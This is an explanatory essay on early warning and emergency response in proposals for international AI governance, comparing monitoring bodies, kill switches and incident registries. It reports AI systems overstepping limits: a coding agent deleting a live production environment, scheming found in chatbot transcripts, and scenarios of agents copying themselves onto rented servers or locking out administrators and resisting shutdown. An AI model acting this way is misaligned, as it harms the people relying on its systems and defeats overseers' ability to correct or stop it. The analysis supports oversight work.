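# Early warning and emergency response in proposals for global AI governance

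## What early warning and emergency response mean for AI

International AI governance consists of the rules, agreements and institutions that governments, companies and international organisations use to try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence across borders. Proposals in this field often pair two tasks, early warning and emergency response. Early warning means collecting and assessing signs of danger, and alerting others, before serious or irreversible harm occurs. Emergency response means coordinated action to contain an event, limit its harm and restore normal conditions.

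Emergency planners usually treat early warning and emergency response as parts of a longer cycle. China's national framework has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery), and Chinese authorities are extending it to advanced AI. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development. Warning matters only because prevention, which is meant to stop dangers from arising, sometimes fails.

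A small case from December 2025 shows the difference between early warning and emergency response. A coding agent (an AI system that acts through software tools as well as producing text) was assigned a routine bug fix at Amazon's cloud business. It chose to delete and rebuild the live production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems acting beyond human control, uses the case as an example of trouble that begins after deployment. The emergency response was the engineers' work to restore the service. Early warning would have meant someone noticing beforehand that agents of this kind do far more than their task requires, and telling the people who set the agent's permissions.

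The two tasks differ in timing. Bollinger and colleagues describe monitoring as a continuous picture of what capable systems are doing, which analysts share before a situation becomes irreversible. Incident response, as they use the term, begins after someone has confirmed an event. They propose a separate body for monitoring partly because of this difference.

Early warning and emergency response also differ, though less sharply, in the evidence they rely on. People who give warnings work with incomplete evidence and probabilities. *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, an opinion article in Global Business Outlook, argues that responders can't wait for proof either. The first hours may pass before anyone can establish that AI played a part, so the rules should cover cases where people only suspect it. That seems right, and it means that the standard of proof has to depend on how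 much harm a mistake would do. A shutdown needs stronger evidence than an inquiry, because a mistaken shutdown may cut off everyone who depends on the system, while a mistaken inquiry wastes some analysts' time.

People who provide early warning assess a danger and tell someone about it, and they need access to information above all. Emergency responders have to change the situation, so they need authority over a company's servers or over the company itself. Success is also harder to measure for warnings than for responses. A response can be judged by the hours it took to contain the emergency and by an estimate of the harm avoided. A warning service has to balance missed dangers against false alarms, and when people heed a good warning, there may be no disaster afterwards to show that it was right.

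### The chain from signal to recovery

Between the first sign of trouble and the return to normal lie six steps: signal, verification, alert, decision, intervention and recovery.

A signal is any observable trace that something may be wrong. Bollinger and colleagues list twelve, drawn from the literature and 14 expert interviews. They include conversation logs in which a system manipulates its user, unexpected connections to outside servers, and work far more sophisticated than the task calls for. Some signals will not last because operators can easily hide them. For example, one agent worked on a code repository for 56 hours without a break, which no human could do, but an operator can instruct the next agent to work only during office hours.

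Verification means determining what a warning signal indicates. Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks want to know who was responsible. With an AI system, they must first determine whether the system is pursuing the wrong goal, a human intruder is steering it, it is operating normally under odd conditions, or the incident is a publicity stunt. Publicity stunts are a real possibility. Later analysis of a social platform designed for AI agents suggested that humans ran or directed a good share of the accounts.

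An alert is a formal message that a danger may exist, with the evidence and how confident the sender is in it. The alert leads to the handoff, in which the people who detect dangers pass the warning and responsibility for the next decision to people who can intervene.

Once an incident is detected, someone has to decide whether it needs an international response. Reporting duties are spreading, but in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for when an incident should go beyond national handling to international coordination. Writing such criteria is harder than choosing a number of victims or dollars. Gomez and Machado point out in their summary of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that a trigger works only if the people who must apply it have the relevant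 data at that stage. Legitimacy also matters. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that authority tends to concentrate temporarily in a crisis, and the response fragments or stalls where others contest that authority.

Intervention is the action itself: withdrawing an agent's permissions, taking a model offline, isolating a network. Some of it can be automatic. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, preset triggers that halt trading when prices swing too far, and The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) recommends the same device for AI systems. (The Future Society is a nonprofit, and the document summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025; its recommendations had notable support in the room but were not a consensus.)

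Stopping an AI system may not stop the harm. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish two difficulties: keeping the AI from doing further damage, and interrupting the process it has already started. They compare the second to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall. Recovery is a separate task, which includes restoring services and finding the root cause, because the same signal will recur if the cause isn't found.

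All of this has to fit inside the intervention window, the time between the first detectable sign and the point after which action no longer prevents the harm. If W is the length of the window, then

t(notice) + t(verify) + t(alert) + t(decide) + t(act) < W

Suppose that W is 48 hours and ministers need 72 hours to agree on who may order a shutdown. Even instant detection would leave them too little time. They would have to decide faster, or an instrument would have to reveal an earlier sign and so lengthen W. Participants in the discussion that The Future Society summarises took a similar view, arguing that reporting rules that nobody can enforce document incidents faster without preventing them. They added that for the gravest events, detecting first and responding afterwards may be the wrong model, however fast the detection. W may be close to zero for such events, and then only measures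 already in place can help.

### Three activities called early warning

The phrase "early warning" covers three activities that look at different things.

Forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do later, using evidence such as trends in test results and public records of chip purchases. Tests before release are partly forecasting, since they examine an existing model to judge what it might do once in use. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have frontier safety policies, which combine such tests for dangerous capabilities with tiers of safeguards planned in advance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* finds these policies closely aligned with the prevention and warning phases of the Chinese framework. A forecast can justify a law, a budget or a drill, but it can't be used to identify which machine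 to switch off.

Monitoring AI systems in use can sometimes provide early warning. The best-developed public example is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank. Its staff collected more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had posted publicly and searched them for scheming, in which a system covertly works against what its users or operators want. Bollinger and colleagues report that they identified 698 credible incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first. Outsiders can therefore find such behaviour without a developer's help. The figures are weaker evidence of how common it is, because the count also depends on how many people use these systems and how many post what they see. Bollinger and colleagues regard open sources as a complement to other evidence, and say that these sources alone cannot detect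 loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

Incident reports cover harm, or something close to it, that has already occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, began with ad hoc reports. By its own account, it helped lay the foundations for the common reporting framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Coverage depends heavily on who makes incidents public. The Future Society notes that they come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

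Reports of past harm can support both emergency response and early warning. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind the Observatory, argued for incident reporting in Britain partly because reports let the government coordinate a response where speed is critical and give early warning of larger harms that could follow. The Amazon outage illustrates both uses. It needed a response from engineers and was over in 13 hours. A service that looks only for catastrophes would have ignored it, but it showed an authorised agent going beyond its task in a live system, which is relevant to anyone running a similar agent where a failure could do more harm.

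Emergency response and early warning call for different kinds of reports. Responders want a short message immediately, even if parts of it turn out to be wrong. Analysts trying to anticipate the next event want causes and context. They also want reports of cases where little happened, which companies have the least reason to disclose.

### Incident, hazard, near miss, emergency, crisis

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A hazard is a source of possible harm that exists before anything has gone wrong, such as an agent with permission to delete a database it has no need to access.

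These distinctions are not fully settled. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* called for a definition that is both precise and adaptable, but those demands conflict. The Future Society distinguishes damage-centred definitions, which count only proven harm to things like health, property or fundamental rights, from concern-centred ones, which also include near misses and hazards. A damage-centred definition suits responders because it gives them a short list of cases that need action, but it excludes most of the reports a warning service would want. If a concern-centred definition is used instead, those reports are included, but responders may overlook urgent cases among them. The proposed compromise is to require reports of severe incidents and open voluntary channels for near misses and early signs. The same document acknowledges that voluntary systems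 suffer from under-reporting, so warning services may still not get enough of the reports they need.

Definitions also differ on whether to include deliberate misuse. When a fraudster uses a convincing fake video, the AI system has worked as intended, so a definition based on malfunctions would exclude the case. Slow, diffuse effects such as job losses from automation may not count as incidents either, because there is no single event to report. Legal definitions of a serious incident also differ.

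"Emergency" refers to the scale of an event. The article in Global Business Outlook proposes reserving "AI emergency" for an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and exceeds any single country's capacity to respond. Under this definition, which has no legal force, even a severe blackout would not qualify if a large country could manage it alone. An emergency declaration is an authorised decision that an emergency exists. It may grant powers, release money or impose duties, and it may come well after the emergency has begun.

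"Crisis" is the loosest of these terms, and many writers use it interchangeably with "emergency". Those who distinguish the two usually do so by who has to act. In Disaster Recovery Journal's *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis*, written for corporate planners, an incident becomes a crisis when its consequences require executive authority and coordination with people outside the original technical chain. By that definition, a modest technical fault can become a crisis if enough people outside that chain have to deal with it.

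### Grades of loss of control

The main concern in these proposals is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. Two influential definitions set different thresholds for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by a large group of experts, counts only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, the European definition would already cover a coding assistant that wiped a database after being told to change nothing. The report's definition would not, because people easily regained control. An alarm based on the European definition would therefore go off constantly, while one based on the report's might go off too late to be useful.

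Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to avoid the difficulty by sorting loss-of-control scenarios into three grades. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 such scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then plotted these by severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and derived the grades from the result.

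Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. Examples include the wiped database and a shopping agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, an American threshold for a cyberattack of national significance, adjusted for inflation. None of the 12 scenarios fell below this limit, so Stix and colleagues do not classify deviations as loss of control.

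In a bounded loss of control, the damage is great but people can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong to this category. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports almost stop working. People eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, and recovery takes a long time.

Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, notably human extinction. The remaining four scenarios are of this kind.

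The grades are useful, but the numbers behind them warrant some caution. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of dollar damage for both severity and persistence, so the two axes in effect show one measurement. They acknowledge that the proxy is imperfect and invite better ones. This limitation matters for emergency planners, who most need to know about persistence. They need a different plan for a costly event that ends when someone revokes a password than for an equally costly one that nobody can switch off.

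Even so, the grades show where early warning and emergency response are each useful. Deviations need little emergency response, but some may be early signs of something worse, and Stix and colleagues compare them to canaries in a coal mine. Emergency response can make the most difference in a bounded loss of control. A strict loss of control is by definition irreversible, so only prevention and timely warnings can help.

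In some cases, there will be no single moment at which control is lost. Stix and colleagues describe a creeping problem, in which events are already heading towards disaster although no damage has appeared. Bollinger and colleagues heard about a more ordinary version in their interviews, in which operators check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Detecting this would require monitoring the operators as well as the agent.

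### Who knows and who can act

Developers know most about how a model behaves, including during internal use before release, when dangerous behaviour often first appears. Businesses that deploy the model see effects the developer does not, and confidentiality clauses commonly prevent each from seeing the other's data. Cloud providers hold server logs, billing records and network traffic. Bollinger and colleagues consider network traffic the most reliable place to look because so much advanced AI reasoning runs through a handful of these providers, but the providers are generally not the ones watching for AI dangers. Victims and ordinary users have the evidence of harm but usually cannot trace its cause.

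Few organisations can act on a warning about an AI model. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer. Governments can compel either to act where the law allows. AI safety or security institutes, the government technical bodies that test advanced models, generally cannot compel them. These institutes depend on companies' goodwill for access to models before release, and The Future Society warns that enforcement powers would undermine that goodwill. Regulators that have such powers often lack the technical staff to interpret what developers tell them.

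## Institutional proposals for one body or two

Designers of an international institution for AI emergencies must decide whether one organisation should both identify dangers and act on them, or whether separate but linked organisations should do so. The proposals published since 2023 range from a body that only monitors to a single organisation that can also shut AI systems down itself, and several leave the choice open.

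### A monitoring body that does not respond

Bollinger and colleagues make the clearest case for separating monitoring from incident response. In June 2026 they proposed an international body whose only job would be to monitor highly capable AI systems. It would not regulate companies, respond to incidents or serve any country's security apparatus. They argue, in a single sentence, that incident response needs a different institutional design and that an organisation that mixes it with monitoring may do neither well.

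They cite no case or interview for this claim. They held 14 interviews, on condition of anonymity, with specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation. They report that the discussion of methods was mostly about the traces that AI systems leave and how far analysts can trust them. On institutions, the interviewees worried about capacity. One asked for "some kind of aggregated model across different institutions" and said that even the teams that detect deepfakes (faked images and recordings), a more established field, were "hanging on by a thread". This supports spreading the work among many organisations, but it has little bearing on whether those organisations should also respond to emergencies.

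The proposed body would be federated, so governments, AI safety institutes, universities, civil society groups and individual analysts could all contribute to monitoring under shared methods. One contributor might follow purchases of AI chips through company filings while another collects reports of odd agent behaviour from developers' forums. Bollinger and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses public information to complement its formal monitoring of nuclear programmes. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the IAEA also has inspectors with legal rights of access, which the AI body would lack.

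Bollinger and colleagues want AI safety institutes to fill part of this gap by acting as bridges, because the institutes have the expertise to check monitoring methods, the standing to convene governments and working relationships with frontier developers. The British institute tests some models before release, and they write that no other independent body has achieved this degree of access. The monitoring body would then depend on the goodwill of the institutes, which in turn depend on the goodwill of the companies.

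Bollinger and colleagues admit that, without binding powers of access, their body couldn't independently obtain the most revealing data. By their own ratings, detecting an AI system that is making unexpected outside connections or copying itself across servers is hard from open sources alone but highly feasible with regulatory access.

They are less clear about how the body would get such access. In their governance chapter, they call voluntary sharing by cloud providers structurally unlikely and regulation the only realistic route in the long run. In their recommendations, they judge compulsory disclosure unlikely to succeed in the current political environment and prefer voluntary sharing with incentives, modelled on the consortia through which financial firms exchange signs of fraud. These positions can be read as a long-term and a short-term plan. Even so, they say the fraud consortia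 took years to build trust, and during those years the monitoring body would lack the data it most needs.

They estimate the cost at about $50 million over the first two to three years, or roughly $17 million to $25 million a year. They base this on the cost of building safety organisations with similar expertise, and offer no itemised budget. Most of the money would come from philanthropists, with limits on the share that any one funder or region could provide. Money from AI companies would count as industry money even if it came through an intermediary foundation. Governments would contribute through multilateral channels. This budget covers only monitoring, so whoever responds to the warnings would need separate funding.

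The proposal is weakest on what happens after the body finds something. It would share its findings with "relevant stakeholders", and Bollinger and colleagues elsewhere mention policymakers, safety researchers and the public, but they give none of these recipients a duty to investigate, reply or act. Human analysts would serve as an "escalation point" for anomalies flagged by software, but the design gives nobody the task of receiving an escalated case. A monitoring body doesn't need its own responders, but it does need to know whom to contact, and those contacts need some obligation to act.

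### One system for detection and shutdown

In *Taking control*, written as recommendations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, Miotti (2025) proposes nearly the opposite design. A Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop AI systems above a cap on training computation, initially 10^24 arithmetic operations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual work.) MAGIC would also carry out safety research and maintain the infrastructure for emergencies.

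That infrastructure has three parts. Regulators would continuously monitor the most advanced AI development. An alarm would inform MAGIC and other officials when the risk exceeded an acceptable level. A "kill switch" would then let regulators halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

Miotti describes the mechanism in more detail for a single country, which he thinks should build its own system before any treaty exists. The system must be able to identify an imminent emergency and respond swiftly. Companies would register every AI project above a certain amount of computation in a government database, and officials would have a direct line to the executives and researchers in charge. A small government team would watch for danger, helped by audits, data-centre monitoring and protected whistleblowers. If the team judged that the risk had passed a preset threshold, it would activate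 the emergency protocol, and the government would tell the developer or the provider of computing power to stop. Miotti also wants regular drills to test the system.

This arrangement almost removes the handoff, because the people who notice the danger also start the response. The threshold already exists, so they don't have to persuade a minister that it is reasonable. Bollinger and colleagues' proposal includes nothing comparable. The obvious worry is that one team could misjudge a danger and shut down a service that millions of people rely on, with nobody in a position to question the decision first.

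The international version does not clearly put monitoring and response in one organisation. Miotti says in one place that the infrastructure would allow world leaders to respond, and in another that regulators would operate the switch. National and international regulators would both do the monitoring, and it isn't clear who would decide if a national regulator thought a model was safe and MAGIC disagreed. A warning might therefore still have to pass from one organisation to another when a dispute would do the most harm.

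MAGIC would also be a developer, with researchers working on the world's most powerful systems in closed facilities on an isolated network. If one of those systems began to behave dangerously, the consortium would have to raise the alarm about its own work. Miotti relies on international governance and strict security to hold it accountable, and he assigns no separate body to monitor it. Bollinger and colleagues insist that a monitor must be independent of the developers it monitors, a condition MAGIC could not meet for its own systems.

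### The ambiguous design of the UN advisory body

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) is the interim report of a group of experts who advised the Secretary-General. It appears to belong with Miotti's proposal because it lists "Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response" as the sixth of its seven functions for international governance and calls for global capabilities to do all three.

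The experts combined the tasks but left open whether the same people would perform them. They wrote that individual institutions or a network of institutions could carry out the functions, and did not choose between the two. They said only that new coordinating and supervisory work should go to "a new organizational structure", with existing institutions as possible nodes around it.

Their list of 15 subfunctions pulls the tasks further apart:

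- Horizon scanning, a report on risks that cross borders, could be in place within 6 to 12 months.
- Stabilisation and response, which includes a shared emergency capacity and "off-switches", would take 36 months.
- Monitoring and verification would also take 36 months, and here it means checking that AI systems comply with international law.

On this schedule, governments would receive warnings for about two years before they had any common means of acting on them. This order is understandable, since experts can write a report long before states agree on who may switch off a model. But warning and response would start out separated, despite what the design's heading suggests. The design also has no subfunction for monitoring AI systems in use for signs of immediate danger. Horizon scanning is too slow for that, and verification is for detecting breaches of law.

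The experts took as models institutions that differ in how much power they have to act. For reporting, they looked to the IAEA and to the World Health Organization's disease surveillance, where governments pass information to an international body and keep most of the power to act. For stability, they suggested a "techno-prudential" approach, modelled on how central banks protect the financial system as a whole. Central banks can usually both monitor a danger and act on it, so an AI institution modelled on them would be much closer to MAGIC than one modelled on disease surveillance.

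### Networks of institutions

In the spring of 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Less than a year later, the search for a single institution had faded, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. Carnegie instead expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none with authority over the others.

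The Carnegie Endowment divides global AI governance into four functions: building a shared scientific understanding of AI, setting standards, sharing benefits, and collective security. Early warning fits best under the first. Emergency response fits under the last, which covers responses to destabilising uses of AI and preparation for existential risks. Several institutions would probably serve each function, so a scientific panel with worldwide membership might have to pass a warning to a small coalition of states with the means to act.

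One good reason to accept a network is that it can start work without a treaty. Another is that its members can change who takes part for each problem. But the Carnegie Endowment warns that without a "high-level conductor", the parts may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and dissatisfied governments can turn to a forum that favors them. As a remedy, it proposes that countries negotiate shared principles and norms.

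A shared principle may be enough for slow problems, but in an emergency somebody has to know that the next decision is theirs, and they cannot learn that from a principle. Differences in membership make this worse. The country whose data centres host a dangerous system might belong to the scientific panel but not to the coalition that wants the system shut down. It could then read the panel's warning but regard the coalition's request to act on it as interference.

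In 2023, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a scientific body to advise governments and a separate technology stability board to deal with disruption. This division doesn't quite match the one between early warning and emergency response, because a scientific body of this kind assesses trends. The UN experts, who wanted something similar, imagined an assessment every six months. Such a body could warn that AI agents were becoming able to copy themselves, but it would be unlikely to notice that a particular agent had just done so. The stability board would have to detect such events itself or rely on someone else to report them.

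*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides international governance into eight functions and distributes them among four model institutions. One would build expert consensus on risks, another would set standards and possibly monitor compliance through audits and licences, a third would spread access to AI, and a fourth would conduct safety research. Emergency response is not one of the eight functions. It appears only in a footnote on good practice, which mentions monitoring after release to identify and respond to unforeseen risks, and so leaves both monitoring and response to those who develop and deploy the models. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, and noted that its list was not exhaustive. Still, the omission shows how easily early work on international institutions could treat monitoring as a way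 to enforce rules and overlook what happens when a system gets out of control despite those rules.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, offers a middle course, with separate organs under one treaty. A council would make the key political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor how states carried them out. There could also be a joint laboratory and a mechanism for settling disputes. A core group of countries could begin, aiming for universal membership later. The scientists and the monitoring agency would know which council to address, which the Carnegie Endowment's network leaves unsettled. But none of the five organs has the job of containing an emergency, so the council would presumably have to ask its members to do it.

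A group of scientists proposed a more decentralised approach in the Venice statement of 2024, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (warning thresholds fixed in advance). The body could later verify that states were complying, and countries that refused might lose access to markets.

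Under this plan, the ability to detect trouble and the authority to act would both remain national, and the international body would make sure that each country had them. I would count it as a joined design repeated in many countries, with common standards between them. Its advantage is that shutdown orders stay with governments, which can already compel companies where their laws allow it. Its weakness is that if a model runs in one country and causes damage in another, the second country depends on the first to detect and report the problem. The scientists called for incident reporting and contingency plans and gave the task to "experts and safety authorities" together, but they didn't say who would activate a plan or who would have to receive a report.

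### The calls of 2026

The newest texts are more urgent in tone and less specific about institutions. The most developed is *The Essential Convergence* (2026), which the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched in Geneva in July. It proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, covering offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and irreversible loss of control. Countries would keep their own regulatory systems and agree on definitions of these risks, minimum safeguards and "collective response mechanisms".

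That last phrase could mean a joint emergency team or little more than consultation, and the summary from the ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, does not clarify which. Sundeep Waslekar, the think tank's president, said at the event that countries could also agree to keep a register of dangerous incidents, but the summary does not specify who would run it or whether it would be connected to the response. He suggested treating models as high-risk from 10^26 or 10^27 operations, which is 100 to 1,000 times Miotti's cap. The two thresholds have different purposes, but the gap roughly indicates how much more development the compact would permit.

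The compact adds one kind of action that the other proposals mostly neglect. Countries without large AI companies could use their purchasing, markets and mineral resources to bargain for better terms and keep dangerous models out. This would give them some power of their own. But this approach is too slow to contain an emergency, and an import ban does little against a system that attacks from abroad.

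On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities. According to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), an account of a Reuters story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, the body would set standards for containment and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists also wanted the most advanced models to start out on computers with no connection to outside networks.

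This plan is mainly for prevention, with a record of the cases in which prevention fails. The account mentions no emergency role for the body. A registry can provide early warning only if someone reads each entry promptly and alerts others who run similar systems. The scientists said the registry should eventually be public, which leaves open who would see the entries before then. They may have trouble persuading governments that a new body is necessary. A few days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the Union's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

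The Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, ended on 23 November 2026 with still broader language. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year. He wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Participants wanted to strengthen institutions' ability to "manage and respond to" such dangers, above all in poorer countries. The summit's formal document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged more investment in those countries' AI capacity. As Xinhua reports them, none of these statements specifies whether detection and response should belong to one organisation or two. Miotti had hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit, but three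 years after that summit Guterres was still asking for a framework.

### Who would detect, decide and act

The table sets out the designs that are specific enough to compare. "Unassigned" means that the proposal gives the task to nobody in particular.

| Proposal | Who detects | Who decides | Who acts | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollinger and colleagues | Federated network of analysts, with safety institutes | Unassigned | Unassigned | Shared findings, with no duty to respond |
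| Miotti | National and international regulators | Regulators or world leaders | Regulators, through developers and computing providers | Alarm, preset threshold and direct lines |
| UN AI Advisory Body | One institution or several | Unassigned | A shared emergency capacity | Information sharing, in a form still to be agreed |
| Carnegie Endowment | Mainly scientific bodies | Various groups of states | Various groups of states | Shared principles and norms |
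| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Scientific commission and monitoring agency | Council | Unassigned | A common treaty |
| Venice statement, in Noema | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities | Common standards and an international forum |
| Global Compact, by the Strategic Foresight Group | Unassigned | Unassigned | "Collective response mechanisms" | Shared definitions and possibly a register |
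| Scientists' letter, in Report | Unassigned, with a registry of incidents | Unassigned | Unassigned | The registry |

To see the differences, suppose an AI agent belonging to a company in one country starts renting servers in another and copying itself onto them, without anyone's permission.

Under Bollinger and colleagues' proposal, an outside analyst might notice unusual patterns in public records of internet addresses and hosting. The monitoring body could ask a safety institute to contact the developer. A responsible developer would probably investigate and stop the agent. If the developer denied a problem or did not answer, there would be no way to escalate the case.

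Miotti's regulators could order the developer or the computing provider to cut the agent off, but they might learn of the agent later than the analyst would. Their database would list large AI projects, so an agent running on a few ordinary rented servers could easily go unnoticed until a whistleblower or a victim came forward. The joined design therefore allows a quicker response to the dangers its regulators can see, but they may see fewer of them.

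Under the Venice plan, the national authority in the developer's country would be best placed to recognise the agent, while the authority in the country hosting the servers could have them disconnected. The outcome would therefore depend on the two authorities communicating with each other. The Carnegie Endowment's network would face the same problem with more participants.

The separate and joined designs could also be combined. The analysts proposed by Bollinger and colleagues could send their findings to a regulator of the kind Miotti describes, which could promise to answer within a fixed time. The analysts would stay independent because they would have no say over the shutdown, and the regulator would learn about systems missing from its database. This could start without a worldwide treaty if one government with legal authority over a major developer or cloud provider agreed to be the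 first recipient.

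## Theoretical arguments for separating or joining the functions

Bollinger and colleagues explain in one sentence why monitoring and incident response need different designs. Scholars of surprise attacks have argued about a similar division for decades, and a simple model from meteorology quantifies part of the argument, namely how much more evidence a shutdown needs than an inquiry.

### When to check and when to intervene

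Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to work out when protecting against bad weather is worth the money. A fruit grower who hears that frost is possible can heat the orchard, which costs money whether or not frost comes, or risk losing the crop. If heating costs C, the crop is worth L and the probability of frost is p, heating saves money on average when pL > C, or p > C/L.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that may be dangerous. Suppose that a shutdown costs 100 units and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the danger is real. (The numbers are invented.) Doing nothing costs 1,000p on average, while an immediate shutdown costs 100 whatever happens. The two are equal when

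1,000p = 100, so p = 10%

Without further checking, then, a shutdown pays above a 10% probability of real danger.

Now suppose that analysts can find out instantly and with certainty whether the danger is real, at a cost of 1. They pay 1 in every case and 100 only in the real ones, or 1 + 100p on average. That is cheaper than doing nothing when

1 + 100p < 1,000p, so p > 1/900, or about 0.11%

An inquiry also has a lower expected loss than an immediate shutdown until p reaches 99%. It is therefore worth opening at a probability 90 times lower than the one that would justify a shutdown without an inquiry.

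Real checks take time. If half the loss occurs while the analysts are checking, a shutdown afterwards still costs 100 but prevents only the other 500. The average cost of checking first becomes 1 + p(100 + 500), and an immediate shutdown is better when

100 < 1 + 600p, so p > 99/600, or 16.5%

At a probability of 30%, for example, the average loss would be 181 from waiting for proof and 100 from an immediate shutdown. The table shows that checking makes sense over a smaller range of probabilities as the check gets slower.

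| Share of the loss that occurs during the check | Check first above | Shut down immediately above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.13% | 49.5% |
| 25% | 0.15% | 28.3% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 16.5% |
| 89% | 10% | 10% |

The last row has no range left. If the check is that slow, the only sensible choices are to act on the first alert or ignore it.

These results assume that the decision-maker knows the probability and cares only about average cost. They also assume that a shutdown always works, costs the same whether or not the danger is real, and never makes things worse. Israel's leaders could not make the last assumption before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) recounts that they received warnings but hesitated to mobilise, partly because mobilisation would hurt the economy and might itself encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

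The model is least useful for the most serious dangers. If the loss is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold for an unchecked shutdown falls to 0.1%, and probably no one can tell a 0.1% chance of losing control of an AI system from a 0.01% chance. In such cases, a government would have to choose its threshold as a matter of policy and could use the model only to work out what that choice implied.

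Nothing in the model requires two organisations. The fruit grower can read the forecast and light the heaters. However, officials face personal costs that the model omits. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, a policymaker who acts on a warning that proves wrong pays a visible price in political capital and damaged relationships. Suppose that this price is another 200 units for every needless shutdown. The official will then act only when

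100 + 200(1 − p) < 1,000p, so p > 25%

Between 10% and 25%, the official would leave the system running although a shutdown would be better for everyone else. An official who also controls the monitoring is tempted not to look, because an inquiry might force an awkward decision. A separate monitoring body removes that temptation but may have the opposite bias, since its staff would take the blame for every danger they missed and suffer little from a shutdown that someone else ordered.

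False alarms can also damage the credibility of the people who raise them. In a note to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts gives the example of David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff in 1973. Israel's commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. No attack came in May, and Elazar lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had challenged. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, and in October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues.

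### Most alerts will be false

Dangerous events are rare, so even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. Betts repeats a story about a retired British Foreign Office researcher who had served from 1903 to 1950. Worriers came to him every year with predictions of war, and he denied them each time. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. His forecasts were almost always accurate, but they gave no warning of the two wars.

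Suppose that a monitoring service receives 10,000 signals, of which 10 are real. Its first screen catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Real signals flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False signals flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 / 108.9 = 8.3%

An 8.3% probability is below the 10% at which an unchecked shutdown pays, but far above the level at which a check does. Suppose, then, that a second team examines each alert independently. It recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones:

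- Real alerts confirmed: 9 × 0.90 = 8.1
- False alerts confirmed: 99.9 × 0.05 = 5.0
- Share of confirmed alerts that are real: 8.1 / 13.1 = 62%

The second check makes a confirmed alert much more credible, but it also rejects one in ten of the real dangers that the first screen found, so the service catches about eight of the ten dangers instead of nine.

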